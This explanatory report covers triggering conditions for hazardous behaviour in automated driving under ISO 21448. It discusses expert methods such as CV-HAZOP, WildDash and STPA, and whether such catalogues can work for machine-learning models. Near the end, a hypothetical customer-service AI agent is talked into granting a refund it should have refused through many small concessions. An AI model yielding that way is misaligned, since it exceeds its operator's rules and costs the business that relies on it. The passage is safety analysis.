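# Identifying the input conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour in machine learning systems

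## What a triggering condition is in vehicle safety

In road vehicle safety engineering, a triggering condition is a circumstance of a drive that leads a system to behave dangerously even though nothing in it is broken. The term comes from ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in June 2022. Companies that build driver assistance and automated driving systems look for these conditions before they sell a vehicle, and can maintain a catalogue of the ones they find. Much of the software in these systems now consists of machine learning models, whose behaviour comes more from example data than from rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers are still working out whether anyone can draw up a dependable catalogue for such models, in cars or in other uses such as language-model agents.

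### A radar on a curve

*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) gives an example (SOTIF stands for safety of the intended functionality). A car has a system that holds it in its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver supervises. The system relies on a radar whose field of view is too narrow for bends. This makes no difference for most of a journey, but when a slower vehicle is in the same lane further round a bend, the radar detects it late, the system brakes too late, and the car runs into the back of it.

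Nothing in this car was broken. The radar, the software and the brakes all did what their designers had specified. The problem was a gap between that design and the conditions on the road, which ISO (2022) calls a functional insufficiency. It may be an insufficiency of specification, meaning that the specification was wrong or incomplete. For example, the engineers may have left a case out of the rule for following distance, or never listed an uncommon road sign, so that the system cannot process it. Or it may be a performance insufficiency, which is a technical limit such as the range of a sensor or the speed of a processor.

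The narrow radar could go under either heading. Conrad and Schildbach count the limited range of a front radar as a performance insufficiency. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, put under specification a detection range that engineers chose badly for the intended roads. The label hardly matters for finding triggering conditions, but it affects the remedy, since a hardware limit calls for a better sensor and a badly chosen range calls for a corrected requirement.

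The technical name for "the intended roads" is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is meant to work. The example ODD in Conrad and Schildbach covers German motorways with an asphalt or concrete surface, straight or curved, with a bank angle of at most 8 degrees. There are no pedestrians or bicycles, the air temperature is between −20 and +50 °C, the wind stays below about 74 km/h, and speeds range from 0 to 130 km/h. A slower car on a bend is well within those limits, so use outside the ODD does not explain the collision.

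### The definition and the chain to harm

Definition 3.30 of the standard describes a triggering condition as a "specific condition of a scenario that serves as an initiator" of a system reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. A second part of the definition, discussed below, covers misuse. A scenario is a stretch of traffic that unfolds over time. In the radar example, the triggering condition is a slower vehicle ahead in the same lane on a curved road.

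Every part of that description is needed. The curve alone does no harm, and on a straight road the radar would have detected the slower vehicle in time. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore treat a triggering condition as a combination. When a camera system misses an object, the condition includes the object and whatever else helped to hide it, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. An entry that reads only "curves" or only "fog" is shorthand for such a combination and is often misleading.

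*Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions* (Neurohr, 2023) distinguishes the insufficiency, which exists at design time, from the triggering condition, which activates it at run time. The insufficiency may do no harm for years. On the curve, it is activated and the radar reports the slower vehicle late. This is an error of one component, which ISO calls an output insufficiency. The error makes the car brake late, and only this vehicle-level effect counts as hazardous behaviour. Late braking creates a hazard, a potential source of harm. The hazard becomes a hazardous event when it coincides with a situation in which it can hurt someone, such as a short gap to the vehicle in front. Harm follows only if nobody gets the event under control. The supervising driver might brake in time, or the vehicle ahead might speed up or change lane.

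The slower vehicle is part of the triggering condition, because the radar detects it late, and it is also what makes late braking dangerous. Czarnecki and Kuwajima distinguish these two roles with examples from a car that uses a camera. Road friction influences whether poor braking ends in a crash, but it does not change the camera image, so it cannot trigger a missed detection. The colour of an obstacle changes the image but does not affect how a failure to brake leads to harm. The colour may or may not have caused a particular miss, and examining the miss will not show whether it did.

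They also consider time, which the standard's model leaves out. A detector that misses an obstacle in a single camera frame delays braking by a moment, and the car can compensate by braking harder. If the detector keeps missing the obstacle in frame after frame as the car approaches, the car hits it. To establish that images on which a detector errs represent triggering conditions, someone therefore has to show that the errors last long enough, and happen at a bad enough moment, to change what the car does.

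ISO illustrates the definition with a different failure, in which an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes hard. The insufficiency is the low accuracy of the system's perception, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake, which the example does not name. It could be the angle of the sign, its height over the lane, the light, or some combination, and an engineer who has only the recording of the event would not know which. The standard calls a suspected condition a "potential triggering condition" until someone has established that it can initiate the reaction.

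A car can also behave hazardously by failing to act. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) describes an automated car behind a truck with plates of ice on its roof. The car's sensors have a limited ability to observe the load of a vehicle in front, so the car keeps its usual distance when it should drop back. When a plate falls, it activates a second insufficiency, the inadequate evasive manoeuvre that the designers specified for falling loads. The encounter involves two triggering conditions, ice on the truck and ice falling from it, which activate weaknesses in different parts of the system.

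The same paper contains the most serious criticism of the vocabulary. Neither ISO 21448 nor the older standard on which it builds defines "hazardous behaviour", although the definitions of hazard, functional insufficiency and triggering condition all depend on it. The standard's diagrams offer only a circular definition, in which hazardous behaviour is what a triggered insufficiency produces and an insufficiency is something that contributes to hazardous behaviour. Putze and colleagues propose starting from harm, which the older standard defines as injury or damage to people's health, excluding damage to property. A hazard is then a potential source of harm, hazardous behaviour is behaviour that can lead to a hazard, and the remaining terms follow in order. This simple repair seems right, and it means that anyone who borrows these terms must first decide what counts as harm.

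### Faults, hazards, misuse and abuse

If a loose connector had made the radar drop out on the bend, the collision could have been identical, but the cause would have been a fault. Faults are the subject of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, which covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, including faults in their software. ISO concedes that one could read a functional insufficiency as a systematic fault, a design mistake that every unit off the line shares, but it keeps the two apart because the countermeasures differ. Engineers working under ISO 26262 assume that the intended function is safe and look for departures from it, and the car with the narrow radar had none.

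In the standard's terms, a bend with slow traffic beyond it is a triggering condition, and the hazard arises from how the car then behaves. In everyday speech, a driver would call the bend and the traffic themselves the hazard. Most triggering conditions lie outside the car, but some are part of it. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes triggering conditions as external factors and lists unusual road users, weather, glare and electromagnetic interference. But the standard also counts tyre pressure and the occupants as part of a scene, and Conrad and Schildbach include a badly lopsided load among the conditions that can disrupt a planner, the component that computes the car's path.

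A driver's misuse of a system can also be part of a triggering condition. ISO defines misuse as use in a way that the manufacturer did not intend, and distinguishes direct misuse, which helps to cause the hazardous behaviour, from indirect misuse, which does not. A driver who switches on a motorway system in a town, where it fails to react to a stop sign, commits direct misuse. Such misuse is a potential triggering condition if it is reasonably foreseeable. A driver who falls asleep while supervising a motorway assistant commits indirect misuse, because the driver can no longer correct the system's steering but did not cause it to steer wrongly.

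The other half of definition 3.30 concerns indirect misuse. Many cars have a camera that monitors whether the driver is paying attention, and this camera also has insufficiencies. A condition that keeps it from noticing a sleeping driver is a triggering condition, even though the camera does not steer. In the standard's worked example, someone is hurt only if one condition sends the car off its proper path, the driver is not paying attention, and a further condition stops the camera from detecting that inattention.

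The standard excludes deliberate abuse, meaning actions that plainly violate a system's intended use. ISO's 2021 pre-publication draft, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, gives the example of a driver who attaches a fake hand to the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks for real ones. The published edition also excludes cybersecurity threats, which are covered by a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal for clarifying Chinese terminology, explains the reasoning behind such a boundary. Safety in this sense concerns failures, insufficiencies, mistakes and foreseeable misuse, whereas security concerns an adversary who, unlike rain that interferes with a radar, pursues a goal and adapts. Language models face similar adversaries daily, and the red-team taxonomies discussed later in this report catalogue their methods.

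### Four areas and a loop

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the system behaves hazardously in them and whether the engineers know about them. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) gives the usual numbering of the four resulting categories.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

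The work aims to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. The radar scenario starts in Area 3, before anyone has thought about bends. It moves to Area 2 when an engineer discovers it, although the car has not changed, and to Area 1 when the car gets a wider radar. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes the same progression for scenarios that software generates and runs in a simulator. A layout that makes the navigation system violate its safety limits counts as a discovery from Area 3, and engineers move it to Area 2 and then, after a fix, to Area 1. Scenarios in Area 4 need no fix, but engineers cannot tell them from those in Area 3 without examining them.

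The numbered clauses of the standard organise this traffic between the areas. Engineers first specify the system and its ODD (Clause 5), then identify hazards and decide how much remaining risk is acceptable (Clause 6). Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, go through the example that the standard offers for emergency brakes that act without cause. The benchmark is human driving. Take the distance *M* that all vehicles cover in a year and the number *A* of rear-end collisions in that year. Then

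*B* = *M* / *A*

is the average distance between such collisions, and unintended braking must not occur more often than once in that distance. A high estimate of *M* and a low one of *A* make *B* longer and the criterion stricter.

The catalogue comes from Clause 7, which requires a systematic search for functional insufficiencies and the conditions that activate them, followed by a judgement on whether the system's response to each condition is acceptable. The search mostly uses expert methods, which the next section describes. Deciding how specific to make each entry is difficult. *When and How Severely* (2026) tested a learned driving model under sensor noise and found that a single noise limit was needlessly strict in four of six scenarios, compared with limits set for each scenario. An entry for "sensor noise" with one threshold for all scenarios would therefore bar the car from conditions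 it can handle.

If the response is not acceptable, Clause 8 calls for a change. For the car with the narrow radar, this could be a sensor with a wider view, a lower speed on bends, or a handover to the driver before the bend. The engineers add the change to the specification and start the process again. If the response is acceptable, they plan their tests (Clause 9) and evaluate the known scenarios (Clause 10), checking sensors, planning and actuators separately and then the assembled system.

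Clause 11 covers unknown scenarios, since Clause 7 is not expected to find everything. Nobody can write a test for a condition that nobody has thought of, so the recommended methods are exploratory driving in real traffic and long trials with fleets of vehicles. These methods are expensive, and Betschinske and colleagues reviewed proposals for reducing the amount of driving but found none that could replace it entirely. The next step is a review of all the evidence, with a recommendation for or against release (Clause 12). Clause 13, new in the 2022 edition, requires the manufacturer to keep monitoring the system once customers are using it and to feed any findings back into the loop.

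Regulators have given the procedure some force. Putze and colleagues note that UN Regulation 157, under which authorities approve automated lane-keeping systems, requires assessors to be competent in ISO 21448. They add that German law accepts compliance with the standard as a state-of-the-art safety assessment. China has its own standard on the subject, GB/T 43267.

### What the standard contains on machine learning

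ISO 21448 contains little about machine learning, although learned components fall within its scope. The introduction lists typical causes of hazardous behaviour without faults: a function fails to perceive its surroundings correctly, copes badly with variations in sensor input or environment, or makes decisions that surprise people. It describes these factors as particularly relevant where machine learning is used. A table matching causes of accidents to standards lists the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms under ISO 21448. According to Conrad and Schildbach, Clause 7 includes known insufficiencies in the specification of machine learning among the things to examine when analysing a planner. Annex D.2, "Implications for machine learning", covers the subject more fully and took up about six pages of the 2021 draft. The annex is informative, meaning that it offers guidance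 and imposes no requirements. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI in road vehicles, has supplemented this guidance since December 2024.

ISO is preparing a second edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, but it will not be published soon. According to the project record, work on the working draft, an early stage, began on 3 July 2026. The scope in that record matches that of the 2022 edition, which also excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse.

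Later sections use several terms from machine learning research. A trained model is a program whose internal numbers, often millions or billions of them, a computer has adjusted until the program's outputs fit a large set of examples. A pedestrian detector, for instance, is trained on many photographs in which people have marked the pedestrians. No one writes a rule for what a pedestrian looks like, so no one can read through the rule to find the case it omits. Developers set some examples aside during training and use these held-out test data to estimate how well the model will perform on new inputs. The result is usually an average, and a good average can hide a kind of input on which the model fails most of the time. The model represents each input as an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar inputs lie close together. Two pictures of cyclists at dusk will tend to be closer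 to each other than to a picture of an empty motorway. The model learns this similarity from its training, and it may not match how a person would sort the pictures. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop the model and the data it receives in use. If a detector trained on summer streets is used in snow, for example, tests on held-out data from the same summer streets will not reveal the shift.

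## How experts compile lists of triggering conditions

Engineers can look for triggering conditions before a system fails, or even before it is built, by working out what could disturb it. Unstructured discussion tends to produce familiar conditions, such as fog, glare and darkness, so safety engineers use procedures that take them through many possibilities in order.

CV-HAZOP is an unusually thorough checklist for cameras that researchers at the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology in Vienna published in 2015. CV stands for computer vision, and HAZOP for hazard and operability analysis, a method long used in the chemical industry.

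*CV-HAZOP*, by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, begins with the problem of choosing test images. A small greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels can take about 10^739,811 forms, too many to test. Nor can anyone mathematically define the set of all images that show a tree and sample from it. The paper instead lists the things that make images difficult, which it calls visual hazards. A visual hazard removes some of an image's information, so it is at most a potential triggering condition, not a hazard in ISO's sense.

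### Following the light

The group considered two other standard methods. Fault tree analysis works back from an accident to its causes, while failure modes and effects analysis starts from the ways each component can fail. The group chose HAZOP because it works when little is known about a system, and because its short "guide words" prompt analysts to imagine deviations.

A HAZOP needs a model of the system, and this one uses a model of information flow. A camera system receives all its information about a scene as light. The light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air or water and strikes one or more objects before it enters the camera. The camera turns it into digital data, which an algorithm interprets. Information can be lost or distorted at each step. The analysts record a problem where it first arises, even if its effect appears only in the final output.

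In a short account of the project, Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger name five "locations" along this path: light sources, medium, objects, observer and algorithm. The full analysis has seven, because it separates the camera's optics and mechanics from its electronics, and separates the properties of one object from the relations among several. In total, 52 parameters describe the state of these seven locations. Those for the medium are transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties such as polarisation, and particles.

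The analysts then apply 17 guide words to every parameter. Seven are standard in any HAZOP: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse and other than. The group added five about space, such as "close/remote", and five about time, such as "faster/slower". This gives 52 × 17 = 884 combinations. For each one, an analyst asks what the deviation could mean, what would follow from it, and how that could harm the result. At least three analysts worked through each location, and the contributors then compared their answers. The exercise took a year. Some combinations have no sensible meaning; the electronics of a camera, for instance, cannot be "remote". Others have several meanings, and the final list had 947 meaningful entries.

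*CV-HAZOP Checklist*, an annotated copy of the list, has an entry for the location "light sources", the parameter "number" and the guide word "less". The analysts interpreted this combination to mean that the scene has fewer light sources than expected. As a consequence, the light is too faint in parts of the scene, and the risk is that the sensor receives too little light from them. The entry ends with that risk, so a safety engineer would have to work out what it could lead to on the road. For example, a broken street lamp might leave a pedestrian in the dark, the pedestrian's pixels would then barely differ from the background, and a detector might miss the person for long enough to delay braking.

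Applying the guide word "more" to the same parameter gave two entries. The first is overexposure, which is obvious. The second is that many lights leave too few shadows, which can confuse an algorithm that relies on them. Guide words are meant to prompt analysts to find conditions like the second, which they could easily miss.

The generic list covers every use of computer vision, so experts have to adapt it to a task by dropping the entries that do not apply, rewriting the others as descriptions of an image, and merging duplicates. *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (Zendel, 2023), a dissertation that collects the group's later papers, includes a version for stereo vision with 117 entries. In this version, "no light sources" becomes a highly underexposed image that is mostly sensor noise, and the test is whether the system detects that its output is untrustworthy. The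 version lacks the entry on too few light sources but has a similar one, in which a narrow beam lights half an object and leaves much of the scene dark.

### Testing the list on stereo cameras

A long list is easy to produce, so the group tested whether its entries correspond to real difficulties. It chose stereo vision, which estimates distance using two cameras mounted side by side. An algorithm finds the same point in both pictures and calculates its distance from how far its position shifts between them. Blank walls, reflections and repeated patterns make the points hard to match.

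Six experts, some of them new to the list, went through the 947 entries. They judged 552 irrelevant to stereo vision and could not decide on 106 from images alone, which left 289. They then searched three public datasets for an example of each and outlined the affected area. Two of the datasets, both from the Middlebury benchmark, show indoor scenes, and the third, KITTI, shows streets.

The group ran six stereo algorithms on the images and counted a pixel as wrong if the calculated shift was off by more than two pixels. The group then divided each algorithm's error rate inside the outlined areas by its error rate over the whole dataset. A ratio of 2 means errors were twice as common in the outlined areas as in the dataset overall.

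| Dataset | Image pairs | Entries found, of 289 | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 1.15 | 1.95 |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 1.47 | 1.97 |
| KITTI | 194 | 76 | 1.05 | 2.23 |

All 18 ratios were above 1, with an average of about 1.6. To check that the outlining itself had not produced the effect, the group also placed boxes of the same size at random in the same images. Error rates in these boxes were close to those for whole images. In a later version of the analysis, which Zendel reprints, the outlined areas were significantly harder than the random boxes across the pooled results of all six algorithms. For one of the six, the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant by itself.

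The KITTI figures are less reliable than the others because KITTI's reference distances come from a laser scanner and cover only about 46% of the pixels, and about 37% in the outlined areas. The coverage is low because reflective, transparent and very dark surfaces disturb the scanner as well as the algorithms. The experiment also had no comparison group of experts who marked difficult areas without the checklist, so it shows that experts with a checklist can recognise what is hard for these algorithms, but not how much the checklist helped.

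The evidence also has limited relevance to machine learning because all six algorithms followed matching rules that people had designed, and none was a trained network. The group's follow-up study in 2017 included one network among eight algorithms and examined five families of datasets. For all eight, images with a listed condition were more common among the difficult images than among the easy ones. But the analysts had been told to pick the image in which each condition was strongest when they had a choice, so the result is weaker evidence of how milder forms of the same conditions affect the algorithms.

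The searches were also useful as an audit of the test data. Of the 117 stereo entries, 50 appeared in none of the datasets. The missing cases included a cracked lens, a camera between two facing mirrors, and a lamp whose reflection lies on the same line of the image as the lamp itself, where the algorithm can mistake one for the other. Each missing entry doubles as an informal specification for a new test image. (How far such a count measures completeness is a question for a later section.)

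### WildDash, a dataset built from the list

The group next applied the list to trained networks. In 2018 it released WildDash, a set of road scenes for testing semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class such as road, person or car. The images come from dashboard camera videos recorded around the world. The group chose 70 of about 1,800 candidate frames for a public set and 141 for a hidden benchmark.

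The researchers could not test each entry separately, because real footage rarely contains enough examples of one condition, and viewers often cannot tell which entry an image illustrates. Blur, for example, can come from movement or poor focus. The researchers therefore merged the relevant entries into ten groups and graded each frame "none", "low" or "high" for each group.

The usual score for segmentation compares the area a network assigns to a class with the area that truly belongs to it. The score is the overlap divided by the total area the two cover, averaged over the classes, and 100 is perfect. A network trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of mostly German streets, scored 63.8 on Cityscapes and 15.4 on the hidden WildDash images. The same type of network scored 27.4 on WildDash when the group trained it on a similar number of images from Mapillary Vistas, a more varied worldwide collection.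 Using all the public Mapillary images raised the score only to 29.8.

The group used this last network to measure the effect of each condition. If *N*, *L* and *H* are the scores on frames graded none, low and high, then

impact = 1 − min(*L*, *H*) / max(*N*, *L*).

The paper prints the formula with *N* and *H* swapped, but only the order used here reproduces its published values. For overexposure, the loss is 1 − 17.0/32.2 = 0.47. The last column of the table gives results from WildDash 2, a successor with more than 5,000 scenes that the group published in 2022.

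| Condition | *N* | *L* | *H* | Impact, 2018 | Impact, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 32.2 | 23.5 | 17.0 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Underexposure | 31.5 | 31.0 | 20.8 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Own car's bonnet in view | 32.9 | 27.8 | 22.4 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Blur | 29.0 | 32.2 | 26.6 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Lens distortion | 31.4 | 28.2 | 26.8 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Dirt or reflections on windscreen | 31.8 | 28.5 | 27.8 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
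| Unusual-looking objects | 29.0 | 30.7 | 27.9 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Covered road surface | 31.0 | 28.6 | 32.8 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Objects hiding one another | 26.4 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Rain, snow or fog | 30.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

Poor exposure lowered the network's score, as the experts had expected, but two other conditions on the list did not. The network scored higher on frames with a heavily covered road surface than on frames with a clear one, and higher where objects hid one another than where they did not. The impact column doesn't show this because the formula cannot give a negative result. The score *L* appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the numerator can never exceed the denominator, and a condition that makes no difference, or even helps, will usually receive a small positive impact from random variation alone. With 141 images spread over three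 grades, that variation could be large. The frames also differ in more than the condition under study. For example, tunnel scenes are dark and had the lowest score of any setting, 19.6, but they are also rare in the training data.

The 2022 study improved on this by testing each difference for statistical significance, and the difference was significant for seven of the ten conditions. It used a harder task, in which the network also has to separate individual people and vehicles, and a different network, also trained on Mapillary Vistas. The order of the conditions changed a great deal. A covered road surface rose from near the bottom to the top, precipitation and fog rose from last to second, and overexposure fell from first to sixth. Since the images, task, score and network all changed together, nobody can tell which of them changed the ranking. It would be unwise to attach a fixed severity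 to any of these conditions.

A comparison within the same study is easier to interpret. The group trained the network for 50 more rounds on a mixture of WildDash 2 and Mapillary images and tested it again on the same hidden frames. The impact of a covered road fell from 0.47 to 0.21, that of rain, snow and fog from 0.30 to 0.15, and that of underexposure from 0.28 to 0.11. Dirt and reflections on the windscreen remained almost as harmful, at 0.26. The test frames and the network's design had not changed, so how much these conditions mattered depended heavily on what the network had seen in training.

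### Other ways of questioning experts

Other researchers have adapted guide words to perception systems. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (2022), from the University of York, discusses the choice of guide words and works through part of an analysis for a road vehicle, mostly with optical sensors. In *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*, Zendel (2023) extends the Vienna list to lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and looks for conditions that may degrade both sensors at once. Finding these conditions is valuable because manufacturers often add a lidar to compensate when the camera fails, and it cannot do so if the same condition makes it fail too.

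In 2022, a group at Tongji University in Shanghai instead used an ontology, a structured vocabulary of concepts and the relations between them. The group describes a perception failure as a chain from a source in the environment, to the stage of perception it disturbs, to the effect on the output. Analysts first build one vocabulary for sources and another for stages, then define which sources can act on which stages, and generate candidate conditions by following these relations. For example, a wet road could disturb the stage at which light reaches the camera by adding a mirror image of a vehicle, and the system might then detect a vehicle that is not there.

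The relations exclude pairings that make no physical sense, a task that CV-HAZOP leaves to the analyst. They also exclude any influence that the analysts failed to define. The group applied the method to a car that can drive itself in limited conditions with a driver ready to take over. It identified 87 triggering conditions and tested 20 of them on the road, and eight led to risky behaviour. This is better evidence than an error rate on images because it concerns what the vehicle did. The rate can be generalised to the other 67 conditions only if the 20 were a random sample, and the trial could not reveal conditions that the ontology had missed.

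CV-HAZOP and the ontology both start with the surroundings and work towards the vehicle. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, instead starts with the losses that analysts want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. ISO 21448 suggests STPA as one way of finding triggering conditions. After stating the losses and hazards, the analysts draw the system as a set of controllers, with the commands each controller gives and the feedback it receives. For every command, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon or continue it too long. They then look for circumstances that could cause each unsafe command.

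For the car with the narrow radar, the loss is an injury in a rear-end collision, and the command "brake" is unsafe if given too late when a slower vehicle is ahead. The analysts ask why the controller might brake too late, and one answer is that its feedback about the vehicle ahead arrives late. They then ask what could delay that feedback, and one possible cause is a bend that takes the vehicle out of the radar's view. In 2023, Robert Graubohm and colleagues worked through a similar example for a driverless vehicle, proposed additions to the method, and criticised parts of its theory.

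STPA ties each condition to a potential injury from the start, whereas a CV-HAZOP entry may describe a poor image that never affects the car. But STPA's last step still depends on the analysts' imagination. If the feedback comes from a trained detector, the analysts have to work out why it might miss a pedestrian, which is the same problem that the guide words and ontologies were meant to solve.

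Ahmad Adee and colleagues at Bosch use recorded data to select scenes for experts to check for missing triggering conditions. Their method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect variables that influence one another, with a table of probabilities for each variable. Experts draw the diagram, for instance with arrows from rain and distance to the quality of a lidar measurement, and a computer estimates the probabilities from recorded drives. For each scene, the computer then calculates how likely an observation at least as unusual would be if the network were right. Very low values flag scenes that the network models poorly. Experts examine these scenes, add any conditions they find missing from the diagram, and repeat the test. The researchers demonstrated the statistical test on lidar data from real traffic.

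This saves the experts from watching hours of recordings and can reveal conditions no one had thought of. Unlike the other methods, it needs data from a working sensor. Experts still have to check each flagged scene, since it may be improbable only because the tables are inaccurate or because rare things sometimes happen. The method may also miss regular failures. If the sensor does badly in every tunnel and the diagram includes tunnels, the computer will learn that poor measurements are normal there.

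Language models can also draft such analyses. In 2023 Yi Qi, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues tried using ChatGPT for STPA of an automatic emergency brake and a system that manages electricity demand. They found that ChatGPT was too unreliable to use without human intervention, but that a carefully designed collaboration could outperform human experts. Following common advice on writing prompts made no significant difference. Today's models are far more capable, so the finding about unaided use may well be out of date. Comparison with experts remains a limited test even for newer models, because an analysis can match or exceed an expert's and still list conditions that never trigger anything. Road trials like those at Tongji would test a drafted list better. A model trained on the safety literature will probably also repeat that literature's assumptions about what is difficult.

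### Difficult for a lens or difficult for a network

Engineers can start a list by analysis while they are still choosing sensors, when changes are cheap and there are no failures to study yet. Each entry also comes with a reason. If an assessor asks why a manufacturer tested for too few shadows, the manufacturer can point to the parameter, the guide word and the consequence, and the assessor can dispute any of them. Methods that find patterns in a model's errors often leave people to guess the reason afterwards.

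The main weakness is that the reasons mostly concern light, lenses and sensors. CV-HAZOP has a location for the algorithm, but the entries there are general. For example, applying "part of" to the algorithm's models produces the entry that incomplete models may cause wrong detections. This is true of every trained network, and a tester could do little with it. Qi, Conmy and colleagues also say in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* that machine learning's special characteristics raise new technical challenges for this kind of analysis.

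In the WildDash results, a network trained on worldwide scenes scored almost twice as high as one trained on a similar number of images from Cityscapes. The pictures were equally sharp or blurred for both networks, so sharpness does not explain the difference. An expert inspecting a clear daylight photograph of an ordinary street would find nothing to list, but a network that was not trained on similar streets could still perform poorly on it.

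A network can also rely on regularities that no expert would think to write down. WildDash includes 15 images on which a road-scene network ought to fail, among them an aquarium and an upside-down street scene. The network produced a confused mixture of road and sky at the top of the inverted street scene because it had partly learned to recognise the sky by its position. Drivers won't encounter an upside-down street, but a steep hill that fills the top of the image with road could cause a similar error, even though a person would find the scene easy to interpret.

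Experts may also make the opposite error and insist on testing conditions that trouble people and cameras but that the network has learned to handle, which wastes time but does not reduce safety. It therefore makes sense for engineers to treat an expert list as a set of hypotheses about a particular network, and to test them again whenever they retrain the network.

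## Whether the idea carries over to learned models

Engineers keep a catalogue because they can act on its entries, by testing for a condition, designing it out or excluding it from the operational design domain (ODD). All of this takes for granted that the system fails in an orderly way, which is a fair assumption about a radar and a doubtful one about a trained network. Spelled out, the case for cataloguing the triggering conditions of learned models has four premises:

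1. People can put the condition into words.
2. The condition causes the failure.
3. The failure rate under the condition is stable.
4. People can make the list complete enough to matter.

The car with the narrow radar satisfies all four, and some simple geometry shows why. Suppose the radar covers an angle of *θ* radians on each side of straight ahead. A vehicle *s* metres further round a bend of radius *R* appears at an angle of *s*/(2*R*), so it is outside the radar's view when

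*s* / (2*R*) > *θ*.

If *θ* is 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), a vehicle 100 metres ahead is out of the radar's view on any bend with a radius below 500 metres. This condition is easy to state, and the geometry explains how it leads to late detection. It does not change over time, and it applies to every car with this radar. A single inequality covers every bend, so nobody has to list them.

A trained detector has no such formula. Its engineers have to infer the conditions from the network, a collection of images and a record of the objects the detector missed.

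### Four hard cases

A detector might miss a pedestrian in front of a shop window full of mannequins. That condition is easy to describe, but it may not be what triggered the miss, because the same photograph contains strong reflections and the pedestrian is wearing a dark coat and has turned half away. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that an object's surroundings, rather than the object, may trigger a miss. Testing this would require an image with a different background and everything else unchanged, and they doubt that this is always feasible. In this example, replacing the window would also alter the reflections and the light on the coat. (A later section covers methods that attempt such changes.) If the engineers wrongly blame the window, they may collect thousands of pictures of shop windows and still have a detector that misses people in dark coats. Even if they are right, the failure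 rate they measure in one city will depend on what its shops display in their windows.

Other failures are repeatable but have no name. Czarnecki and Kuwajima mention misses caused by a particular kind of image noise, or by the general appearance of a scene, that no one can easily describe. An engineer might be able to produce the miss by adding the noise and end it by removing the noise. This would be good evidence that the noise is the cause, but the engineer might still be unable to say how it differs from harmless noise. The entry could then consist of the images themselves, or of a second model that recognises similar ones. That is enough for retesting the detector after each round of training, and perhaps for a warning system in the car. But nobody could write the condition into an ODD, explain it to a driver, or work out from weather records how often it will occur in another country.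 The methods in the next section often start with a group of similar images and look for a name afterwards.

Fog and darkness might each be harmless alone but cause a missed detection together. An engineer who starts with a clear day and changes one condition at a time will not find that failure. The number of possible combinations is a bigger problem. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British standards body BSI, Hawkins (2025) works through the example of a camera-based stop-sign detector and lists six features that could affect it. Rain, fog and glare have four settings each, while ambient light, obstruction of the sign and damage to it have three each, which makes 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations. Covering every pair of settings takes far fewer tests, because 25 well-chosen combinations include all 183 pairs at least once. However,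 those tests can overlook a failure that requires three conditions, and Hawkins's example of a challenging combination has three: fog, a partly hidden sign and low light.

Language models are the hardest case, because the input is the whole conversation up to the next reply. Suppose a customer-service agent grants a refund it should have refused, after forty messages in which the customer mentions a bereavement, corrects the agent on a small point and gets it to agree that rules have exceptions. No single message would have produced the refund on its own. The trigger could be described as "small concessions led to a large one", but two reviewers could disagree about which conversations fit that description.

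Finding the cause is harder still. If a tester deletes only the remark about the bereavement, the agent's later condolences refer to nothing, and the result is a conversation that would never have taken place. If the tester lets the conversation continue from the point of the deletion, everything after it may change as well. The same transcript can also lead to a refund on one run and a refusal on the next, because these models usually choose their words partly at random. Even a single conversation therefore has a failure rate, which the tester can only estimate by running it many times. Checking every possible conversation would also be hard, because even with just 20 kinds of message, a conversation of ten messages could take 20¹⁰ forms, or about ten trillion.

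Investigators often lack the transcript too. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) looked at public databases of AI incidents, which rely on news articles and voluntary reports, and found that they did not contain activity logs or details of the system and the tools it used. Without this information, an entry can describe the harm but hardly the condition that triggered it.

### Estimating rates instead of finding causes

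Czarnecki and Kuwajima conclude that identifying triggering conditions "may neither be feasible nor necessary to assure safety". The hard cases support their doubt about feasibility. They add that, by 2023, research on explaining the decisions of networks had not produced methods that would help with the safety of automated driving in practice. Their suggestion that identifying the conditions may be unnecessary is bolder. To judge whether a car is safe enough, a manufacturer needs to know how often the car will crash, and in principle it can find this out without knowing why the detector errs.

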